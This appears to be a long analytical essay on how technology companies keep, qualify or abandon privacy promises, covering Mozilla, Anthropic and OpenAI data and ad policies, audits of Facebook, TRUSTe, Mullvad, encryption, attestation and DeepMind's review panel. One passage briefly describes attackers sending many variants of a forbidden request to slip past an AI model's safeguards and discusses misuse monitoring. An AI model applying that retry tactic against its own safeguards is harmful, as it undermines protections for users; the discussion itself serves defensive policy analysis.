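Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to answer the question of whether Firefox sold people's personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will," and called this a promise. In February 2025 Mozilla introduced terms of use for Firefox and deleted that answer from its website. Users noticed because the site's code is public.

Mozilla explained within days that it had dropped the blanket claim because some laws define the sale of data very broadly. California's definition, for example, includes making data available to another company in return for anything of value. Mozilla shares some data with partners for optional advertisements on Firefox's new-tab page and for sponsored search suggestions. It said it removes identifying details, shares only totals, or uses technical methods to protect privacy. It now says it does not sell data "in the way that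 most people think about 'selling data'".

Mozilla's explanation is plausible, and a company should correct a promise that may be legally inaccurate. But Mozilla could have kept the promise and explained the exceptions beside it. It had also become more interested in advertising. Most of its revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine, and in 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, an advertising technology company. Nobody has shown that Mozilla began selling browsing histories, so its conduct may have changed little, but the new wording made it freer to change its conduct later.

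The new terms also appeared to give Mozilla a broad licence to use whatever people typed into Firefox. After users protested, Mozilla denied that it wanted the data for AI and rewrote the clause to make clear that it claimed no ownership of their content, but it did not restore the old promise.

### Anthropic and training on users' chats

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used to train its models on a consumer's conversations only if that person opted in, except for some material that users reported or its safety systems flagged. By default, it kept chats for 30 days, as it had announced in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. Most of its rivals had different policies.

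On 28 August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) said it would give users "the choice" to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. To keep using Claude, existing users, who saw a pop-up window, had to decide by a deadline. The law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave that deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic's page now shows 8 October, so the company seems to have extended it.

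Users could refuse, but Anthropic had set the training switch to "on", according to the research firm EMARKETER. Anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the switch had agreed to training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, records the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic described it as giving people a new choice, but users could already choose, and the new terms reversed what happened if they did not.

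If users allowed training on their chats, Anthropic kept those chats for five years instead of 30 days. It also kept users' feedback on Claude's answers for five years. The 30-day period still applied to users who refused, and anyone could change the setting later or delete a conversation to keep it out of future training. Wheeler noted that Anthropic could still process chats flagged for safety review, even if the user had opted out.

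Anthropic said it wanted the data to make its models more capable and to improve its systems for detecting scams and abuse. EMARKETER added that the company also had a commercial reason, because models risk stagnating without fresh and varied conversations to learn from. Forgoing the data had little downside when Anthropic was competing for cautious early users, but it had since become a significant disadvantage.

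Anthropic handled its change better than Gateway did. It announced the change publicly, emailed users and asked them to choose. The new terms applied only to "new or resumed" chats, so a conversation that someone never reopened stayed under the old policy. This largely avoids the retroactive use that the FTC called unfair. But if someone resumes a long conversation from the previous spring to ask one more question, the new terms seem to cover all of it, even though they may have written most of it when Anthropic's default was not to train on it.

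Like WhatsApp's pre-ticked box in 2016, a switch that is already on raises the question of whether tapping "Accept" beside it amounts to express consent. The question matters less here because so little old data was involved. Anthropic probably complied with the FTC's position, but it must have expected many people to leave the default unchanged.

The change covered paying subscribers on the Pro and Max plans as well as people on the Free plan, including when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through those accounts. It did not cover businesses, schools and governments on commercial terms, or developers who build Claude into their own products.

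### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI never made a firm pledge to keep ads out of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at Harvard in May 2024 that ads were a "last resort" as a business model and that he found combining ads with AI unsettling. That December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads, then said it had no active plans for them. In 2025 Altman began to speak more favorably of ads and praised those on Instagram.

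In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States, and it began the following month. The ads were for adults using the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription, and would not be shown to businesses or people on more expensive plans. Someone who heard ads described as a "last resort" in 2024 could reasonably have expected something different, but the phrase describes a preference and leaves the company room to change its mind. Most of OpenAI's users do not pay, and the service costs a great deal to run, so the reason for the change was foreseeable.

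When OpenAI introduced ads, it made promises that were much more specific than anything Altman had said before. It pledged that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from them and never sell them users' data. It would label ads and keep them separate from answers. It also said it would choose ads partly by the topic of the conversation and, unless users turned personalisation off, by their past chats.

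The promise therefore prevents advertisers from reading the chats but still allows OpenAI to use them for advertising. Facebook made the same distinction in 2016, when it said it would not give WhatsApp numbers to advertisers but used them itself to choose ads. This matters less to users who mainly worry about strangers reading their conversations than to those who did not want anyone to use a question about debt for marketing.

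Some of these promises are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled, but to find out whether advertising has affected an answer, an outsider would have to compare many answers with and without a sponsor's influence. Small effects would be hard to separate from the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

Anthropic made the opposite pledge on 4 February 2026, days before it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. It wrote that Claude would stay free of ads, that no sponsored links would appear beside conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed a kind of advertising that OpenAI had ruled out.

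The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic also said it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision, but it did not promise to ask users first. For now, breaking the pledge would be embarrassing because Anthropic advertised it to one of the largest television audiences in the world. Users would also notice an ad in Claude as easily as one in WhatsApp.

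### Who can make a lab change its terms

Large business customers fared better than consumers when Anthropic changed its terms again in 2026. Some had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the company did not store their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June, it no longer offered this for its most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered those models. Zero retention continued for older models, so customers kept what they already had but could not use the best new models on the same terms.

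Anthropic's reason was safety. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it can miss the pattern. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default, and that it recorded every exception in a log that reviewers could not alter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

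Banks, hospitals and law firms found this difficult, since many operate under strict rules about who may see their data. They could also turn to OpenAI, which on 19 August announced a safety system that would detect patterns of misuse while keeping zero retention. The software would send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

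Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, which *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) and other news reports described as a retreat. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic confirms the main point but presents the change as a joint design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse and warn the customer, without any Anthropic employee needing to read anything.

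Anthropic's retreat from its retention rule gave customers more privacy. Businesses still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in storage they control, as iTnews' *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy* explains. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, temporarily giving up the stored record of their data that it had called necessary in June. A privacy promise conflicted directly with a safety measure, and commercial pressure helped decide which Anthropic would compromise first.

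The new arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login. It may work less well against a customer that is misusing the model itself, because that customer would receive the warnings. Limiting the system to eligible organisations may reduce that risk.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission "and never will". Consumers have no comparable promise. The June rule also still applied to subscribers without enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The article noted that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

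A court order against OpenAI in 2025 divided customers in much the same way. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and the court made it preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said this conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to its users. Dataconomy reported that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI had not chosen to break its promise to consumers, and its duty to keep new chats ended that September. But events can prevent a company from deleting data as promised, a risk it avoids if it never stores the data.

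| Episode | Consumers | Large business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Court order on ChatGPT chats, 2025 | OpenAI had to keep chats, including on paid plans | Enterprise and zero-retention customers unaffected |
| Claude training, 2025 | On by default, with five-year retention | Exempt |
| ChatGPT ads, 2026 | Ads on the free and cheapest plans | No ads |
| Claude retention, 2026 | Already had their chats stored | Lost zero retention on new models in June, regained it for eligible customers in September |

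Customers with contracts and bargaining power seem to get firmer promises. Changing a negotiated contract usually requires both sides' agreement, and the customer can claim damages if the contract is breached. A large bank can also take its business elsewhere, and a lab will notice the loss. The Team plan is an exception, because the court order covered it even though it was a product for businesses. Larger customers were protected by the kind of agreement they had, while small firms often buy on standard terms, much as consumers do.

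Bargaining power is only part of the explanation. Business data often includes other people's secrets, so a lab that trained on it without permission might face lawsuits from several parties. Even the largest customers can find the terms changed for new products, as happened in June 2026. Those customers got most of what they wanted in less than three months, while consumers who disliked the 2025 training default had to find the opt-out setting themselves.

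### Ten companies' commitments to the UK regulator

The material that labs collect from the web may include personal data about people who have never used a chatbot. These people cannot reject a lab's terms or stop being its customers, so a regulator has to negotiate for them. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

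The ICO had chosen 11 companies to supervise based on their UK market share, their risk of breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It paused its supervision of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reported that the ten AI companies promised clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of their safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it uses their data in developing a model. Apple said it would document why it processes training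 data and what it filters out, and add this to its assessment of whether its interests justify the processing.

Both examples are more about explaining data use than limiting it. People can learn from Anthropic's new policy why the company has their data, which may help them object, but the policy does not reduce how much the company collects. Explanation still has some value under British law, because a company that has written down its purposes will find it harder to claim later that a new purpose was always included.

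These commitments are stronger than a founder's blog post and weaker than the conditions on Google's purchase of Fitbit. The ICO knows what each company promised and says it is monitoring progress. It has also warned that it will intervene where organisations "proceed without adequate safeguards" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). But it can fine a company that falls short of a commitment only if the company has also broken data protection law.

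The ICO acknowledged that current methods of training models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. For example, removing names from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a database. If ministers respond by relaxing the law, people in Britain could lose some of the protection that made the companies' October commitments worth having, even if the companies keep all of those commitments.

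## Outside audits and technical limits

Users can read a company's new terms, but they usually can't see whether the company follows them. OkCupid's users learned from a newspaper that the company had given away their photos five years earlier. An outsider with access can check on users' behalf, or the company can build its product so that its promises are hard to break.

The value of an outside check depends on who pays for it, what the checker can see, what standard applies and who reads the result. The early assessments of Facebook's privacy programme had weaknesses on all four points.

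### PwC's assessments of Facebook

FTC officials expected a lot from the regular outside assessments that Facebook's 2012 consent order required. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

Facebook hired PwC, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information during the two years from February 2015. Yet in late 2015 Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about its users, according to MIT Technology Review. The consultancy had data on 87 million people, according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report. Cambridge Analytica had probably gathered most of this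 data before the period PwC reviewed, but Facebook responded to the discovery during that period. When the news broke in 2018, nobody outside the companies knew whether Facebook had told PwC about the discovery.

PwC could have followed its instructions and still missed the problem. Facebook and Google had chosen a method that accountants call an attestation, which Gray (2018) explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*. The company's managers write statements about their own privacy programme and choose the criteria for judging it, and the assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. Gray, who worked at the FTC but was writing in her own time, quoted a security expert who compared a similar process to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

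The seven points on Google's list included having a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Its assessor confirmed that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its staff and gave managers a form to fill in when a privacy problem arose. None of this would show what Google did with a particular person's data. Gray contrasted a checker who asks whether a company has a rule against weak passwords with one who tries to set up an account with a weak password.

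The public learned even less than the FTC did. The Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy* described PwC's 54-page report as so heavily redacted that readers could not tell what the firm had studied. It was also unclear whether the assessors had seen any of Facebook's source code. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said the country had been trying to do this oversight "on the cheap". The FTC, a small agency, saved a great deal of money by having companies hire their own assessors.

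PwC's next report was very different. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC told Facebook in June 2019 that it could not finish the assessment, but would otherwise have found the controls "not operating with sufficient effectiveness". Facebook had not properly authorised outside developers and had no adequate procedure for handling misuse of data. By then the FTC had been investigating Facebook for over a year, and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook's controls may have got worse, but it seems more likely that PwC had started to look harder, and an assessor that finds serious faults only after they are widely known is a weak safeguard.

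### A stricter assessor

Under the 2019 settlement with Facebook, assessors could no longer rely mainly on what managers told them and had to gather and test evidence themselves (FTC, 2019). The settlement also banned Facebook from misleading them. Facebook still chose the assessor, but the FTC could approve or remove its choice. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also gave the Justice Department a right of approval.

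The assessor's reports also went to more readers. Protti (2021) announced the first report for Facebook in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* and said it had gone to the FTC, the Justice Department and a privacy committee of independent directors. JD Supra explained that Facebook's managers could not attend that committee's meetings with the assessor.

In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that no material gaps remained. The proposal would also have required Meta to honour the earlier privacy promises of any company it bought. Such a rule could have helped WhatsApp's users in 2016, when WhatsApp began sharing their data with Facebook.

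A company that chose its own assessor got a favourable report under one set of rules and a critical one under another. This suggests that independent testing and the regulator's power to remove the assessor can partly offset the conflict of interest. The comparison is imperfect, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had also given everyone involved reason to be more careful.

### TRUSTe and the market for privacy seals

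Unlike an assessor working under a consent order, TRUSTe did most of its work without a regulator reading its reports. It sold certifications to websites, which displayed its seal to reassure visitors that the sites' privacy practices met TRUSTe's standards.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, the researcher Benjamin Edelman tested whether TRUSTe's seal was a sign that a site could be trusted. He took more than 500,000 of the most popular websites, as reported by a large internet provider, and compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used automated tests to look for untrustworthy sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

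In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2006) found that the difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. This suggests that it did not arise simply because certified sites were larger shops that did more with people's data and so had more chances to misbehave. He attributed it to adverse selection, meaning that an easily obtained seal attracts the wrong applicants, because a dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known one does. A strict certifier would turn the dubious shop away, but Edelman pointed out that certifiers earned a fee for each seal they issued and nothing for a refusal. He found much better results for a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, so paid certification does not have to fail.

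TRUSTe disputed the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of distrust. It added that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that it had listed another by mistake. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. TRUSTe had a fair point about using SiteAdvisor as the measure, because a site can send far too much email without breaking its privacy policy. But TRUSTe conceded that, as a certifier, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which was Edelman's main complaint.

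TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but the FTC (2015) later found that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 (The Register, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*, 2014). That is less than $200 for each missed check, so the penalty may have been smaller than what the checks would have cost.

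| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What the checker relies on | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC at Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook | Managers' own statements, with supporting evidence | FTC, with a redacted version for the public |
| Assessor at Facebook, 2019 settlement | Facebook, with approval from US officials | Its own tests and samples | FTC, Justice Department and board committee |
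| TRUSTe | The certified website | TRUSTe's standards, with yearly checks it often skipped | Visitors, who see only a seal |
| Monitoring trustee for Fitbit | Google, with the European Commission's approval | Access logs, records, staff and a technical expert | European Commission |

In every row, the examined company pays the checker. Two arrangements are stronger because a public authority can reject the checker and the checker can look beyond what managers choose to say, though neither gives the public a full report.

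### When the police came to Mullvad

A promise not to keep data can face a harder test, because someone with legal power may eventually try to obtain the data. VPN services, which hide what people do online by sending their traffic through the service's own servers, often promise to keep no logs of that activity. Customers can't inspect the servers, so they can't tell whether a company is secretly keeping logs.

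On 18 April 2023, at least six Swedish police officers arrived with a search warrant at the Gothenburg office of Mullvad, a VPN company. Mullvad said they intended to seize computers containing customer data. Staff argued that no such data existed, so a seizure would be illegal, and showed the officers how the service worked. After consulting the prosecutor, the police left without taking anything.

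Mullvad had made this outcome easier by collecting very little data. According to The Verge, it doesn't ask new customers for an email address and identifies each one only by a random account number. An employee therefore could not have handed over a list of names, even by mistake.

The police visit was still weaker evidence than a full forensic search, because the account comes mainly from Mullvad and the officers accepted a demonstration instead of taking a machine away to examine. But the officers had a warrant and a reason to find something, and Mullvad had no control over when they came, whereas PwC was working for a client under an agreed plan.

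Other no-logs promises have failed this kind of test. PureVPN had advertised that it did not log its customers' activity, but a 2017 FBI affidavit in a Massachusetts stalking case showed that it had records linking a suspect's home and workplace to the same account. A privacy seal on its website would not have stopped it from keeping those records.

### What encryption takes away from the company

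Mullvad keeps its promise by not having the data. A messaging service has to handle people's messages, but end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading them.

When someone installs WhatsApp, the app creates two mathematically linked keys, sends the public one to WhatsApp's servers and keeps the private one on the phone. When that person messages a friend, their phone combines its private key with the friend's public key to get a secret number that only the two phones can work out. It scrambles the message using that number, and WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled text. The phones keep changing keys during the conversation, so a thief who steals today's key can't use it to read last month's messages.

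WhatsApp could try to intercept and read messages by giving the sender a false public key. The two users can detect this by comparing a code on their phones. Hardly anyone does, but WhatsApp cannot know in advance who will. It could also send out a new version of the app that leaks messages, but outside researchers might find the leak by taking the app apart. A secret breach is therefore possible despite the encryption, but difficult and risky for a company with billions of users.

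Even with encryption, WhatsApp can see a person's phone number, whom they contact and when, which groups they belong to and roughly where they connect from. Messaging a cancer clinic and then a solicitor reveals something about a person even if nobody reads the messages. Everything WhatsApp gave Facebook under its 2016 terms was information of this sort.

WhatsApp finished introducing encryption for all messages and calls in April 2016. This left an important gap, because backups stored with Apple or Google did not have the same protection. WhatsApp added encrypted backups in 2021, but users have to turn them on. Meta also receives messages to its AI assistant in readable form, and when a user reports a chat, WhatsApp receives some of the chat's recent messages.

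Within those limits, WhatsApp's encryption has lasted more than ten years. It remained after both founders left and the promise of no ads was broken, and Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* confirmed in 2026 that it was still on by default. It has lasted partly because Meta would have to change the app on everyone's phone to remove it, and researchers would notice. Meta also has less reason to remove it than it might seem, because it can sell advertising using the information that encryption leaves exposed, and privacy is one of WhatsApp's main attractions.

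### Apple and Instagram withdraw encryption

A company can usually remove a technical limit for future data, even if it cannot undo the limit for past data. Apple and Meta have both removed such limits, for different reasons.

By default, Apple holds the keys to most of what people store in iCloud, its online storage service, and can hand over the contents when the law requires it. Its optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keeps the keys on the user's devices, so Apple has no readable copy to hand over. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK. The government had secretly given it a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases,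 confirmed the notice's existence on 19 November 2026.

The withdrawal affects ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes. Apple said that 15 others, such as saved passwords and health data, would keep end-to-end encryption, as would iMessage and FaceTime. The backups are especially important because an ordinary iCloud backup can include a copy of the key to a person's stored messages.

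Apple also repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" into its products "and we never will". As far as outsiders can tell, it kept that pledge, but it did so by withdrawing ADP from British users. Those who never turned ADP on have about the same protection from a legal demand as if Apple had kept a key for itself.

Apple cannot switch off ADP for people in Britain who were already using it, because it doesn't have their keys. It has said that they will have to switch it off themselves to keep their accounts. Twenty-one months later it had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple could have changed an ordinary privacy policy for everyone overnight. The encryption has protected these users' data for longer, although Apple can still make them choose between it and their accounts.

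The British government argues that it is asking for nothing new. A spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". On this view, elected governments and judges, not Apple, should decide how much criminals can hide. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Whatever it decides, the case shows that the law can be used to undermine a privacy pledge as well as to enforce it.

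Nobody is known to have forced Meta to end encrypted chats on Instagram. In 2019 Zuckerberg set out a "privacy-focused" plan for Facebook's services built around encrypted private messages (VPN Central, *Meta will remove encrypted Instagram DMs after May 8, 2026*). Instagram began to offer encrypted chats as an option in 2023. In March 2026, it updated a help page to say that they would end on 8 May (MacRumors, *PSA*, 2026). It also told users through a pop-up in the app (9to5Google, *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption for Instagram DMs soon*). Meta went through with it in May (CADE Project, *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*).

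Meta said that few people had used the feature and pointed those who wanted encryption to WhatsApp. Usage probably was low, but Meta had never turned the feature on for everyone. A company that leaves a protection off by default can expect few people to use it, and can later cite low usage as a reason to remove it.

Meta could drop Instagram's encryption easily because most users would notice no difference, whereas dropping WhatsApp's would remove a protection from everyone who uses it. The durability of a technical promise may depend as much on whether the protection is on by default as on the quality of the cryptography.

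### Proving what an AI service runs

End-to-end encryption works for messages because WhatsApp's servers only have to deliver them. An AI model has to process the text itself to produce an answer, and the most capable models are too large to run on a phone, so the text has to be decrypted on the AI company's computers.

Confidential computing is an attempt to get around this. The processor sets aside a sealed area for a program and encrypts the memory it uses, with keys that stay inside the chip. Even an administrator in charge of the machine should not be able to look in. The user still has to know that the right program is running in there, and for this the system uses remote attestation, which is hardware proof of which software a machine is running. It works roughly like this:

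1. As the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single line of the program would produce a different fingerprint.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of approved software.
4. If both match, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can open it. If not, it sends nothing.

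Outside researchers can then search the software on the list for anything that stores or copies people's requests. The phone's check links the software they examined to the software that handles the data. PwC's work at Facebook had no such link between the documents PwC reviewed and what the company's computers did.

The best-known system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and left out the tools engineers would normally use to log in and inspect them. It publishes the server software for inspection. Later that year, it let researchers run a copy on their own Macs and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But Apple makes the chips, the server software and the phones that check them, so users must still trust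 that it hasn't built a weakness into the hardware.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, spreads that trust across several companies. It lets people use AI to summarise unread messages or help them write, while preventing Meta from seeing the text. Meta uses chips from AMD and Nvidia, sends requests through another company's relay so that it cannot easily tell whose they are, and has an outside company keep the list of approved software. Meta would need help from others, or a flaw in their products, to cheat unnoticed. The feature is optional and covers only some of WhatsApp's AI tools.

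OpenAI and Anthropic have both been interested in confidential computing as a way to protect their models from thieves as well as to protect customers' data. OpenAI called in May 2024 for AI chips that would keep a model encrypted until the moment it runs, and Anthropic published a study of confidential computing with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025. The same sealed area can serve both purposes, but a lab doesn't need to let outsiders inspect its software to guard against theft, and without that inspection users learn very little about how the lab handles their data.

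The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could then forge attestations, including for machines with Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a bigger worry for users who want protection from the company that owns the building than for those worried about a distant hacker. Apple tries to deal with this by inspecting its server parts before installation while an outside observer watches, so this technical limit still depends partly on a human check.

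### Which AI promises could pass such a test

| Promise | Could attestation check it? |
|---|---|
| "We delete your chats after answering" | Yes, if the published software keeps no copy and the text never leaves the sealed area |
| "Our staff can't read your chats" | Yes, on the same conditions |
| "We don't train on your chats" | Yes if the chats never leave the sealed area, no if the lab also stores them elsewhere |
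| "You are using the model we tested" | Yes, by matching the model's fingerprint, even if the model itself stays secret |
| "Advertisers don't influence answers" | Partly, since it could rule out an advertiser's input during the chat but not a bias from training |
| "We tested this model for severe risks" | Partly, since it could show that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was any good |
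| "We will hold back a model that is too dangerous" | No |

The promises at the top of the table are about what a computer does with a piece of text, so a fingerprint of the software can mostly show whether a lab is keeping them. AI labs have also qualified these promises most often. A consumer who wants to return to old conversations needs the lab to store them, although the lab could encrypt them with keys kept on the user's devices. Safety monitoring, Anthropic's reason for storing business customers' prompts, is harder to reconcile with a sealed system. A lab could run its detection software inside the sealed system and let out only a warning, and outsiders could check the published code to see exactly what that warning contained. Publishing the code would also show attackers how the detection works, unless the lab kept that part secret and asked a trusted inspector to review it.

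Attestation also can't stop a lab from changing its mind. The lab can publish a new version of the software that keeps copies, and users' devices will accept it if the lab controls the list of approved versions. But the lab would have to put that version where researchers could see it, so it would be changing the service openly, as Instagram did. This would make a silent breach like OkCupid's much harder.

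The last promise in the table depends on a lab's judgment rather than on software that an outsider could inspect. The lab decides whether a model is too dangerous by weighing uncertain test results against the drawbacks of a delay, perhaps while a competitor is about to release something similar. To check that decision, an outsider would need to see the results, talk to the people who produced them, and have the authority to disagree.

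## Review panels, charters and trusts

A chip can confirm which software a server runs, but people have to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release, or whether patients would accept a new use of their medical records. Some companies have given a group of people a say in such decisions. Facebook let its users vote, the AI lab DeepMind appointed a review panel, OpenAI put its business under a non-profit board, and Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors. How well such a body protects people depends on who appoints it, what it can see, what it can block and who can abolish it.

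### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms, and the new ones seemed to let it keep using people's photos and posts after they closed their accounts. After users protested, Facebook restored the old terms that month and then promised to hold a user vote on any future change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The vote would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

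Facebook held three user votes, and turnout never came near the 30% needed to make a result binding. In April 2009 about 666,000 people voted, roughly three-quarters of them for Facebook's new terms. In June 2012 about 343,000 voted on a new data policy, which Facebook adopted although about 87% of them opposed it.

That November, Facebook proposed to end the votes. The same proposal would also let it share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram, which it had just bought. Enough people commented to trigger one last vote. When it closed on 10 December, 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing rules and 79,731 to replace them. The result would be binding only if about 300 million people voted, 30% of Facebook's roughly one billion users. That was more than twice as many as had voted in the US presidential election a month earlier. Turnout was below 0.07%, and Facebook abolished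 the votes.

Facebook argued that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality, and campaigners could reach 7,000 by asking people to paste in the same text. But Facebook had chosen both thresholds, which made a vote easy to trigger and practically impossible to win. Facebook could also rewrite the terms that granted the right to vote, so that right was no safer than the privacy rules it was supposed to protect.

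### DeepMind's promise about patient data

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI lab, in 2014. The next year DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a public hospital group in London, on an app called Streams. The app warned doctors and nurses on their phones when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, which can kill and has few early symptoms. It relied on a standard formula from the National Health Service (NHS) and used no AI, though DeepMind hoped to add it later.

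Patients had reason to worry, since DeepMind's owner made most of its money from advertising and already knew a great deal about them. In 2016 DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised that at no stage would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", as quoted in Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018). DeepMind also promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

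The first data-sharing agreement did not fit the promise very well. The Royal Free signed it in September 2015 with Google UK Limited, not with DeepMind, and then handed over five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. Nobody had told the patients or asked for their consent. The appeal judges Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) later noted in *Prismall v Google* that the agreement let Google and DeepMind use the records for more than treating patients. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and that November the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced it with a tighter contract, which DeepMind published with few redactions.

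In July 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by supplying the records to test Streams. According to TechCrunch, the commissioner said patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use. The ICO ruled against the hospital group because it controlled the data, while DeepMind only processed it on the hospitals' behalf. DeepMind (2017) still accepted some of the blame, writing, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." It admitted that it had built tools for clinicians without thinking enough about patients.

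Google later told a court that the tests had used the records of only 200 to 300 patients. The patients' lawyer disputed this, and the judges did not need to settle it. If Google was right, the tests used fewer than one in 5,000 of the records the Royal Free had sent.

The ICO's finding concerned the hospitals' legal duties to their patients. It did not show that DeepMind had passed anything to Google's other businesses, so as far as outsiders could tell, the "never be connected" pledge still held.

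### A panel that could see a lot and block nothing

DeepMind set up its review panel in 2016, at the same time as its health business. Suleyman personally chose the nine unpaid members, who included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became chair. Suleyman wrote that he wanted critical people "to yell at us".

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that it had almost unlimited access. Its members signed no secrecy agreements, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and saw the hospital contracts without redactions. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for staff and for outside experts of their choosing, and covered the difference when they spent £59,315. Security analysts found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, none serious, and a law firm found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its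 contracts or breached patients' confidence.

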